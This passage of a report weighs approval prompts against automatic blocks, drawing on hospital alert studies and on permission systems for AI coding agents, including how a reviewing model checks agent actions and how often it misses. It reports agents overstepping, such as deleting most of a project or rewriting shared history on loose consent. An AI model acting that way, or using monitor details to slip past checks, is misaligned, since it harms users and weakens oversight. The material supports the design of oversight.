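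The experiment has a single author and took place in a simulation with no real money or messages at stake. Participants finished in about 11 minutes, which is too short to show what happens after weeks of prompts. It had no formal ethics review, because Yan had no access to a review board. Assignment was also partly non-random, because after the initial recruitment Yan put all new participants in the rules group to bring its size closer to the others. These late additions didn't create the result, which also appears among the 94 people recruited before that change. Only 16 of them had written rules, but those 16 blocked 25 points less overreach than the people who approved every action (9.8 to 40.2).

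### When people stop reading

Yan's participants answered at most 18 prompts. Over longer use, people often stop reading prompts or turn them off, as doctors do with frequent alerts.

Zhong and colleagues judged that problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports of file misuse. In 80, the harness approved actions automatically, for instance because the user had switched to YOLO mode to avoid answering hundreds of prompts. In 31, a prompt did not make clear what the command would do (a few reports fall into both groups). One user of the coding agent Cursor turned off its deletion protection to let it remove duplicate files, and Cursor later deleted 90% of the project. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the harm could not be fully reversed.

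These reports can't be used to estimate how often approval prompts fail, because people don't post complaints about prompts that worked. An AI agent also did much of the classification, which the researchers then reviewed. Users weren't the most common source of failure in these reports. Zhong and colleagues found model errors in 168 reports and harness failures in 218.

Salerno and colleagues asked programmers about permission requests in 18 interviews and a survey of 115 people, 107 of whom answered those questions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that the agent hardly saved time if "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another said they read nothing when work was due in three hours. The survey relied on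 volunteers describing their own habits, so the true share who read requests carefully is probably lower.

Among the programmers, 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said the same of requests they did not expect. This suggests that people can still give some attention to a risky request if it stands out from the routine ones.

Programmers' instincts about reading files may be less reliable. Almost all of them (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds, but secrets can leak through reading, and leaks made up 17% of the harmful operations that Zhong and colleagues classified. Most (61.7%) said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, but a prompt may not show that they are doing so. For example, when an agent builds a program that includes a malicious component, the user sees an ordinary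 build command while the component reads the user's login key.

### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic can see how its users answer permission prompts, but it also sells a product that is more attractive with fewer of them. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of prompts, and Anthropic gave a figure of 97% in August 2026. Like a high override rate in a hospital, this doesn't prove that people are careless, because most of the commands are safe. It is more telling that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, and that 62% of users have either bypassed the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

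Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automatic reviewer, auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

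The testers may have been less careful than usual because they worked in a test environment, with none of their own projects at risk. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked in the same sessions, which matters because a reviewer that refused everything would have scored 100%.

In auto mode, a second model replaces the person at the fourth step of the sequence. According to Anthropic, edits inside the project and actions that only read files run without review. The second model checks all other actions against what the user asked for. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so that these can't persuade it to make a bad decision. It also doesn't receive the files and web pages the agent has read, since they may contain instructions planted by an attacker. The model first does a quick yes-or-no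 check, then a slower check of any action the first one flagged.

When auto mode blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without trying to bypass the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness prompts the user. If no user is available, the harness ends the run.

In Anthropic's earlier tests, this process blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls by the company's employees. It let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the history of a shared project.

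Even with a 0.4% rate of false blocks, most blocks may be false. Suppose one call in 1,000 is dangerous. Among 10,000 calls, auto mode would catch about 8 of the 10 dangerous ones and block about 40 harmless ones, so only about 17% of its blocks would be justified. This is tolerable because the agent usually just has to try again after a false block. If every block interrupted a person, that person would soon learn to approve blocked calls without checking them. With so many false blocks, the number of blocks is also weak evidence of success. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer included a block, but doesn't say how many of those blocks were justified.

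Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work, and a model graded the harm.

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans. This weakens one of Wang and colleagues' arguments. In their April 2026 count, none of the 21 products had a model check each action against the user's intent, which they took as a sign that automatic judgement wasn't reliable enough. A major product now does something very similar by default, although this shows only that one company trusts the method.

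### Every action, or fewer and better prompts

The case for having the user approve every action is that only the user has some of the necessary information. In one entry in Anthropic's incident log, a user told an agent to "cancel my job", meaning a task running on shared computers. The agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it might have been the wrong job or somebody else's. Wang and colleagues argue that even a perfect model can't resolve such ambiguities, because the request doesn't contain the necessary information. The user can't put it all into rules beforehand either, without knowing what will come up. They add that an attacker who can manipulate the agent may be able to manipulate a reviewing model in the same way.

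Yan's result supports this side, since people who approved every action blocked the most overreach. But they worked in unusually favourable conditions. The prompts described each action in plain language, including the amount of money or the recipient, and 7 of the 18 actions were overreach. It's much easier to stay alert when problems are that frequent. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among what could be dozens of routine ones, which is more like a long coding session.

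The case for fewer prompts is that people have limited attention and switch off the protection altogether when prompted too often. The fall from 17% to 5% in the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers rejected fits this. But fewer prompts would not be enough, because testers who had seen hardly any still approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. Fatigue therefore can't be the main reason they missed them. They may not have understood the commands, or may not have cared what happened in a test environment. In Yan's experiment, too, participants with ten prompts blocked no more overreach than those with eighteen.

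Adding an ordinary prompt to an automatic check may also achieve little. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only 6 of them. Blocking every command that either auto mode or a tester rejected would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. A careful engineer working on their own systems would surely do better. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for people who actually check each action, and it still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

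The content of the remaining prompts therefore matters at least as much as their number. Zhong and colleagues would have the prompt name the file the agent is about to read instead of the command that reads it. Salerno and colleagues suggest stating whether the action can be undone. Yan suggests showing users, before they choose "ask", how many prompts that rule is likely to produce. Neither Yan nor Salerno and colleagues have tested whether these changes make people refuse more of the actions they should refuse.

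Yan also proposes that the software learn from repeated answers. If a user keeps approving messages to the same colleague, the software could offer a rule that allows them. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a preference, because the user may be tired or facing a deadline. Yan recommends asking the user to confirm the new rule, but this is a safeguard only if the user reads that prompt more carefully than the earlier ones. If the user confirms the rule without reading it carefully, keeping the rule narrow limits the damage.

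The evidence supports asking for approval before each consequential action when the task is short and the user can understand the consequences. When an agent works for hours, requiring approval for every call mostly leads people to stop reading the prompts or turn them off. It's better to let such an agent do reversible work freely and require approval for only a few actions, with prompts that explain their effects. One such prompt would have been enough for Yue's inbox. The agent could have read and sorted her email without interruption. At the first deletion, the harness could have stopped it and shown her how many messages would be deleted, the cut-off date, and whether she could recover them.

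## How to decide between advising and blocking

One prompt was clearly worthwhile for Yue's inbox, but the case of the old kidney test is harder to decide. The hospital needs to know what a block would achieve beyond advice, and what problems the extra delays would cause.

### A way to compare them

The comparison below is this report's own, and nobody has tested it on real decisions. It covers one trigger at a time and assumes that a cue appears whenever the trigger fires.

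| Symbol | Meaning | Kidney example (invented figures) |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Chance that a flagged action is wrong, which is the trigger's positive predictive value | 12 of 100 flagged doses are wrong |
| *H* | Harm averted by stopping a wrong action | 10 |
| *C* | Cost of stopping or delaying a right action | 1 |
| Δ*a* | Extra share of wrong actions that a block stops, compared with advice | 75% instead of 30%, or 0.45 |
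| Δ*b* | Extra share of right actions that a block stops or delays, compared with advice | 50% instead of 12%, or 0.38 |
| Δ*t* | Extra cost of handling each cue | 0 |

*H*, *C* and Δ*t* have to share a unit. Here, one unit is the harm done by delaying a routine dose until the afternoon.

If a flagged order is wrong, which happens with probability *p*, a block raises the chance of stopping it by Δ*a*, and stopping it averts *H*. If the order is right, a block raises the chance of delaying it by Δ*b*, at a cost of *C*. The doctor also spends extra time on every cue, whether the order is right or wrong. Blocking is therefore better than advising when

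*p*·Δ*a*·*H* > (1 − *p*)·Δ*b*·*C* + Δ*t*

For every 100 flagged orders in the kidney example, blocking stops about 5.4 more wrong doses than advising does, a benefit of 54 units. It also delays about 33 more right orders, a loss of 33 units, so blocking has a net benefit of about 21 units over advising.

Solving for *p* gives the lowest positive predictive value at which a block is worthwhile. With no handling cost, it is

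Δ*b*·*C* ÷ (Δ*a*·*H* + Δ*b*·*C*) = 0.38 ÷ 4.88 ≈ 8%

If delaying a correct order does 5 units of harm instead of 1, the threshold for blocking rises to 1.9 ÷ 6.4, or about 30%. A trigger that is right 12% of the time would justify a block when the delay does 1 unit of harm, but not when it does 5.

Even a small handling burden can matter. In *Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing* (Boettcher, Shallal and colleagues, 2026), clinicians took a median of seven seconds to acknowledge an alert about antibiotics for sinusitis. A telephone call takes minutes. Adding 0.1 units of burden per cue would raise the 8% threshold to about 10%.

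Published trials rarely report Δ*a* and Δ*b* separately. The 44-point gap in the Philadelphia warfarin trial, for example, combines dangerous orders with necessary ones, and separating them would require someone to judge each order. The alert that only required an answer had no detectable extra effect. If Δ*a* is zero, blocking is not justified, however much harm the action could cause.

In other settings, a more forceful cue can make a large difference. *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* reports a randomised trial in which a statistical model, rather than a fixed rule, triggered the cue. Clinicians decided to screen patients 18 times as often with the interruptive version as with the non-interruptive one. They documented an assessment at 22% of visits with the interruptive version, compared with 8% in the same clinics a year earlier. But this cue prompted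 clinicians to do something extra, so its effect may not carry over to a cue that holds back an order they already want.

### Reversibility, urgency and the other blocks

If the user can undo an action, *H* is smaller. An email agent that moves the wrong messages to a bin for 30 days does little harm if the owner notices in time. With the other kidney figures unchanged, cutting *H* from 10 to 0.5 raises the threshold from 8% to 63%. Making an action reversible can therefore remove the need to block it.

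Urgency raises *C* more when the release takes longer. Suppose each hour of delay does one unit of harm to a patient with a suspected clot. A five-hour wait for the laboratory gives a *C* of 5 and a threshold of 30%. If a pharmacist can release the order within 12 minutes, *C* is 0.2 and the threshold is under 2%. The pharmacist would also release some wrong orders, but even if that lowered Δ*a* from 0.45 to 0.3, the threshold would be only about 2.5%. Paying for a pharmacist at night may do more to make the block worthwhile than improving the trigger.

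Each new block can also reduce Δ*a* for the existing ones, because people who see more interruptions pay less attention to each. Khan and Schnipper (2026), in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, interviewed 22 staff at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. The clinicians among them described losing trust after too many false alarms and overriding most alerts, whether or not the alerts were appropriate. These habits are self-reported, but Anthropic's testers also refused fewer dangerous commands after many prompts.

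A hospital that judges each block by itself will miss this harm. Suppose a new block fires 500 times a month with a positive predictive value of 10%. With the other figures as before, it gains 54 units a month. The hospital already has blocks that fire 1,000 times a month and are right 30% of the time. If the new block makes doctors 5 percentage points more likely to click through those, the hospital loses 150 units of protection a month and saves 35 in delays. Overall, adding the new block leaves the hospital 61 units a month worse off.

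### When software should act, ask or stay silent

Interface designers have used this kind of reasoning since the 1990s. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied it to LookOut, a Microsoft program that estimated from each email the user opened the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It could do nothing, ask the user, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment.

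Horvitz assigns each possible outcome a value between 0 and 1, weights it by its probability, and has the software choose the option with the highest expected value. The values in this table are invented.

| | User wants an appointment | User does not want one |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1.0 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Stay silent | 0.3 | 0.9 |

With these values, LookOut should stay silent if the probability is below 29%, ask if it is between 29% and 78%, and act if it is above 78%. The thresholds depend on the situation. An unwanted calendar window is more annoying to somebody absorbed in other work, so LookOut should require a higher probability before acting. Going without help is worse for a user in a hurry, so the threshold for acting falls.

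An approval prompt is the "ask" option for an AI agent. Horvitz uses the probability that the user wants the action, while *p* in the comparison above is the probability that the action is wrong, but both rules weigh one kind of mistake against the other. However, Horvitz gives asking a fixed value, which effectively assumes that the user will answer sensibly. Δ*a* has to be based on how people actually respond, and they approve many actions they should refuse.

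LookOut's question disappeared if the user didn't respond, which does no harm when the question is about a calendar entry. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2011) points out that Horvitz's approach does not cover late or missing answers, and that the best strategy changes once waiting can cause harm, as when a hospital holds an anticoagulant order.

In long tasks, designers must also decide when the agent should ask the user to check its work. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, argue that a model of single decisions does not extend to tasks whose steps depend on one another. They first watched eight people supervise agents and found that users repeatedly checked the work, found an error and corrected it, after which the agent redid the later steps. Their model places checkpoints to minimize the expected time for the whole task. In a test with 48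 people, these checkpoints cut the average completion time by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end. The model suits work that an agent can redo, but it would underestimate the harm of an irreversible mistake because it accounts only for lost time.

### A deletion, a drug pair and a clumsy sentence

Suppose a coding agent wants to delete a shared folder permanently, and a wrong deletion does 1,000 units of harm while a short delay does 1. With Δ*a* and Δ*b* as before, a block is worthwhile if more than about one deletion in 1,200 is wrong. An ordinary approval prompt may stop far fewer wrong deletions than this calculation assumes, since Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Even if Δ*a* is that low, a block is worthwhile if more than about one deletion in 360 is wrong.

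The prompt would then be better than advice but would still let through most of the wrong deletions, so the agent's developer should also keep a recoverable copy.

If the user never authorised the agent to delete anything, the agent shouldn't decide whether to delete by comparing expected values. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao et al., 2026) extends Horvitz's approach to AI agents and adds two hard limits. The agent may not take an action outside its verified permissions, or one whose chance of causing severe loss exceeds a set maximum. It compares expected values only among the remaining actions, so no expected benefit can justify a forbidden deletion. The agent may still ask for permission, but it can't infer permission from the user's past behaviour. These limits are part of a formal model in a survey, and the difficult part in practice is estimating the chance of a severe loss that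 has never happened.

The risky drug pair is a harder decision because some patients need both drugs at once. Suppose a delay causes 1 unit of harm for nine out of ten patients whose orders are right, and 41 for the tenth, who is critically ill. The average harm, *C*, is 5, so the trigger has to be right about 30% of the time to justify blocking. If the software recognises the urgent cases from the diagnosis, or a pharmacist releases them immediately, *C* falls back towards 1 and the threshold falls towards 8%. Because the Philadelphia alert delayed or interrupted treatment for four patients, the hospital should block this pair only with a fast release that covers both drugs.

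A minor wording suggestion should never block. Suppose an AI writing assistant flags a clumsy sentence that will cost the recipient of an email five seconds. If dealing with a block takes the writer seven seconds longer than ignoring a coloured underline, the block wastes time even when the assistant is always right and the writer always obeys. More generally, a block can't be worthwhile if its extra handling cost exceeds the harm it might avert. (The sum would come out differently for a notice with a thousand readers, which is one reason publishers employ copy editors.)

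### When nobody knows the numbers

A hospital manager might object that nobody can supply these quantities, and there is good support for that objection. In *A Tool for Evaluating Medication Alerting Systems*, Zheng, Van Dort and colleagues (2021) asked 18 staff who had set up or maintained prescribing software at six Australian hospitals how well their medication alerts worked. Eight gave negative opinions and two positive, but none could offer any data.

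The hospital still has to choose a cue, and its choice will imply some view of the quantities. Horvitz points out that even designers who set a threshold directly, without calculating anything, are making an implicit judgement about benefits and drawbacks. Writing that judgement down at least lets a colleague disagree with it.

A rough estimate of how much worse a wrong order is than a delay is often enough. With the invented Δ*a* and Δ*b*, a trigger that is right 30% of the time justifies a block if a wrong order does at least twice as much harm as a delay. At 12%, the wrong order has to be about six times as harmful, and at 2%, about 41 times. A committee of doctors and pharmacists can probably say whether a wrong anticoagulant dose is more than six times as bad as a dose delayed until the afternoon, even if they would never agree on an exact number. If they can't tell, advising and blocking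 are probably close in value, and the hospital should advise, because a message is less likely than a block to wear out people's attention.

The objection is stronger for rare disasters. A hospital may have no record of the event it fears, and multiplying a tiny guessed probability by a huge guessed harm can justify almost any block. It is more honest in these cases to set a limit, as Tang and colleagues do, and to say that it rests on judgement.

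### Should professionals decide for themselves?

Doctors have a more personal objection. They trained for years to make these decisions, and they answer for them. Some blocks do express distrust. One member of a committee that approves alerts told Khan and Schnipper that "we don't trust the [end-user] to do the right thing", and found this frustrating. Committee members also described a strong preference for too many alerts over too few.

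The comparison already accounts for part of the objection. If doctors rarely order the wrong drug, *p* is low. If they read advice and act on it when it's correct, advice already stops most wrong orders, so Δ*a* is small. Either one counts against a block. So does a doctor's knowledge of the patient, because it makes the doctor more likely to be right when the software is wrong.

But competent people also make slips. If a doctor prescribing methotrexate accidentally clicks "daily" instead of "weekly", a block can catch the mistake without overruling the doctor's professional judgement. Clinicians in Boston admitted that they click through alerts when they are busy with something more important, such as admission orders. They also supported blocks for serious risks, and one said that when the safety risk is higher, it is fine if "you must respond to it before you can move on".

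The objection is most convincing when the doctor has considered the problem, knows something the software doesn't, and has no way to proceed. That is a reason to allow an override and to show the doctor the evidence behind the block. The objection is less convincing as an argument against making the doctor stop at all, since the patient bears most of the harm from a slip. Professionals can also decide together in advance whether to block an action, as the medical staff at the Cleveland Clinic did for duplicate tests, so that a doctor who is blocked is following colleagues' judgement as well as the software.

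### From a silent trigger to a live block

Before showing anyone a cue, the hospital should run the trigger silently, recording when it would have fired. The silent run usually lasts a few weeks to a month at Brigham and Women's. Boettcher and colleagues' sinusitis alert fired silently 3,137 times over four months in 2024, before a Detroit health system switched it on in 2025.

Designers can start even earlier by using old records. *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Critical Deterioration in the PICU* describes a simulation of how many alerts a prediction model would have produced for past patients in a children's intensive care unit. The researchers varied the alert threshold, how often the model made a prediction, and how long further alerts were suppressed after each one. A hospital can use such a simulation to reject a clearly unsuitable trigger without interrupting anyone.

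Next, reviewers should judge a random sample of the flagged orders to estimate the positive predictive value, the share that are actually wrong. If 24 of 200 are wrong, the estimate is 12%, but the true figure could be from about 8% to 17%. That would barely support a block if delays do little harm, and would rule one out if they do five times as much. The reviewers should also note which of the correct orders were urgent, because delaying a few of those can account for most of the harm from blocking.

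If the value is low, the hospital should improve the trigger before making the cue more forceful, because prescribers may override even alerts that interrupt them. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, examined 101,492 drug-allergy alerts from one year at the University of Alabama at Birmingham's hospital. Each alert paused the order until the prescriber accepted it or gave a reason for overriding it, and prescribers overrode 98.9% of them.

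The severity of the recorded reaction hardly affected how often prescribers overrode alerts. They overrode 98.5% of alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions and 98.9% of the rest. Doctors told the researchers informally that they often expect these alerts and pick a meaningless override reason, such as the default.

Most of the alerts had a weak basis. Only 9.7% were for a drug on the patient's allergy list. The others were for a related drug, such as codeine for a patient with a recorded morphine allergy. In 70% of cases the patient had already received the drug that set off the alert, and in 52% of all cases they had received it after the allergy was recorded.

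If the hospital had responded to all those overrides by requiring a call to a pharmacist, the pharmacy would have received about 275 calls a day at the same volume, most of them probably pointless. Masud and colleagues propose using the patient's history to suppress alerts instead, and estimate that this could remove between 52% and 70% of them. If none of the suppressed alerts was a true warning, the positive predictive value would double at the lower figure and more than triple at the higher one. That might still not justify a block, because a trigger that had been right 2% of the time would then be right between 4% and 7% of the time, below even the 8% threshold.

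Nobody has tested this way of suppressing alerts on live orders. The researchers assumed that patients who had received a drug had tolerated it, and did not check for reactions. Some drugs, such as the antibiotic vancomycin, can cause a reaction in a patient who tolerated them before. Masud and colleagues suggest excluding such drugs from the suppression and replacing some interruptions with a passive note about the patient's history. They also report that hospitals hesitate to switch off even ineffective alerts because of legal liability.

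A better cue can also make the right action easier. The sinusitis alert offered the recommended antibiotic with the five-day course already filled in, and clinicians could still choose another by selecting "alternative antibiotic is required". The share of patients who received the recommended treatment rose from 7% to 30%. The study compared care before and after the alert, without a control group, but the use of supportive treatments such as nasal sprays changed little, which suggests that the rise wasn't part of a general improvement in sinusitis care. The study didn't check whether the patients needed an antibiotic at all, and many people diagnosed with sinusitis don't.

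The hospital should then test the override under time pressure, because a release that works in a meeting room may fail on a night shift. Staff could work through timed simulations that include some wrong orders and some urgent correct ones, while the pharmacist is on another call. The test should measure how long the urgent orders wait and how many wrong orders are released. If doctors release everything, Δ*a* is close to zero, and if they can't release the urgent orders, *C* is too high.

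When the block goes live, the hospital should monitor delays as carefully as prevented errors. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* recommends tracking response times, reasons for overriding and later safety problems rather than a single override rate. With a block, the hospital also has to look for orders that doctors abandoned and never placed again, because the software records those as successes. If the hospital first introduced the block on randomly chosen wards and gave the others advice, it could estimate Δ*a* and Δ*b* instead of guessing them.

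According to Khan and Schnipper, the administration at Brigham and Women's Hospital considered an alert successful if it fired as designed and gave accurate information, regardless of whether it changed treatment or slowed clinicians down.

Finally, every block needs an end date or a review date. Brigham and Women's has thousands of interruptive alerts and retires between zero and two a month. At two a month, retiring even 2,000 alerts would take more than 80 years. A member of the information systems team admitted that they had "probably slacked a bit" on reviewing alerts after six months. The team also has to take proposed changes to the committees that approved the alerts, and those committees are often reluctant to give them up.

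With an expiry date, whoever wants to keep the block would have to justify it. For the kidney rule, the hospital could have the hold revert to an advisory message after six months unless a doctor and a pharmacist, neither of whom requested the hold, review the delays it caused and the wrong doses it stopped, and decide to renew it. A block against a fatal and irreversible mistake should stay in place until the review is complete.
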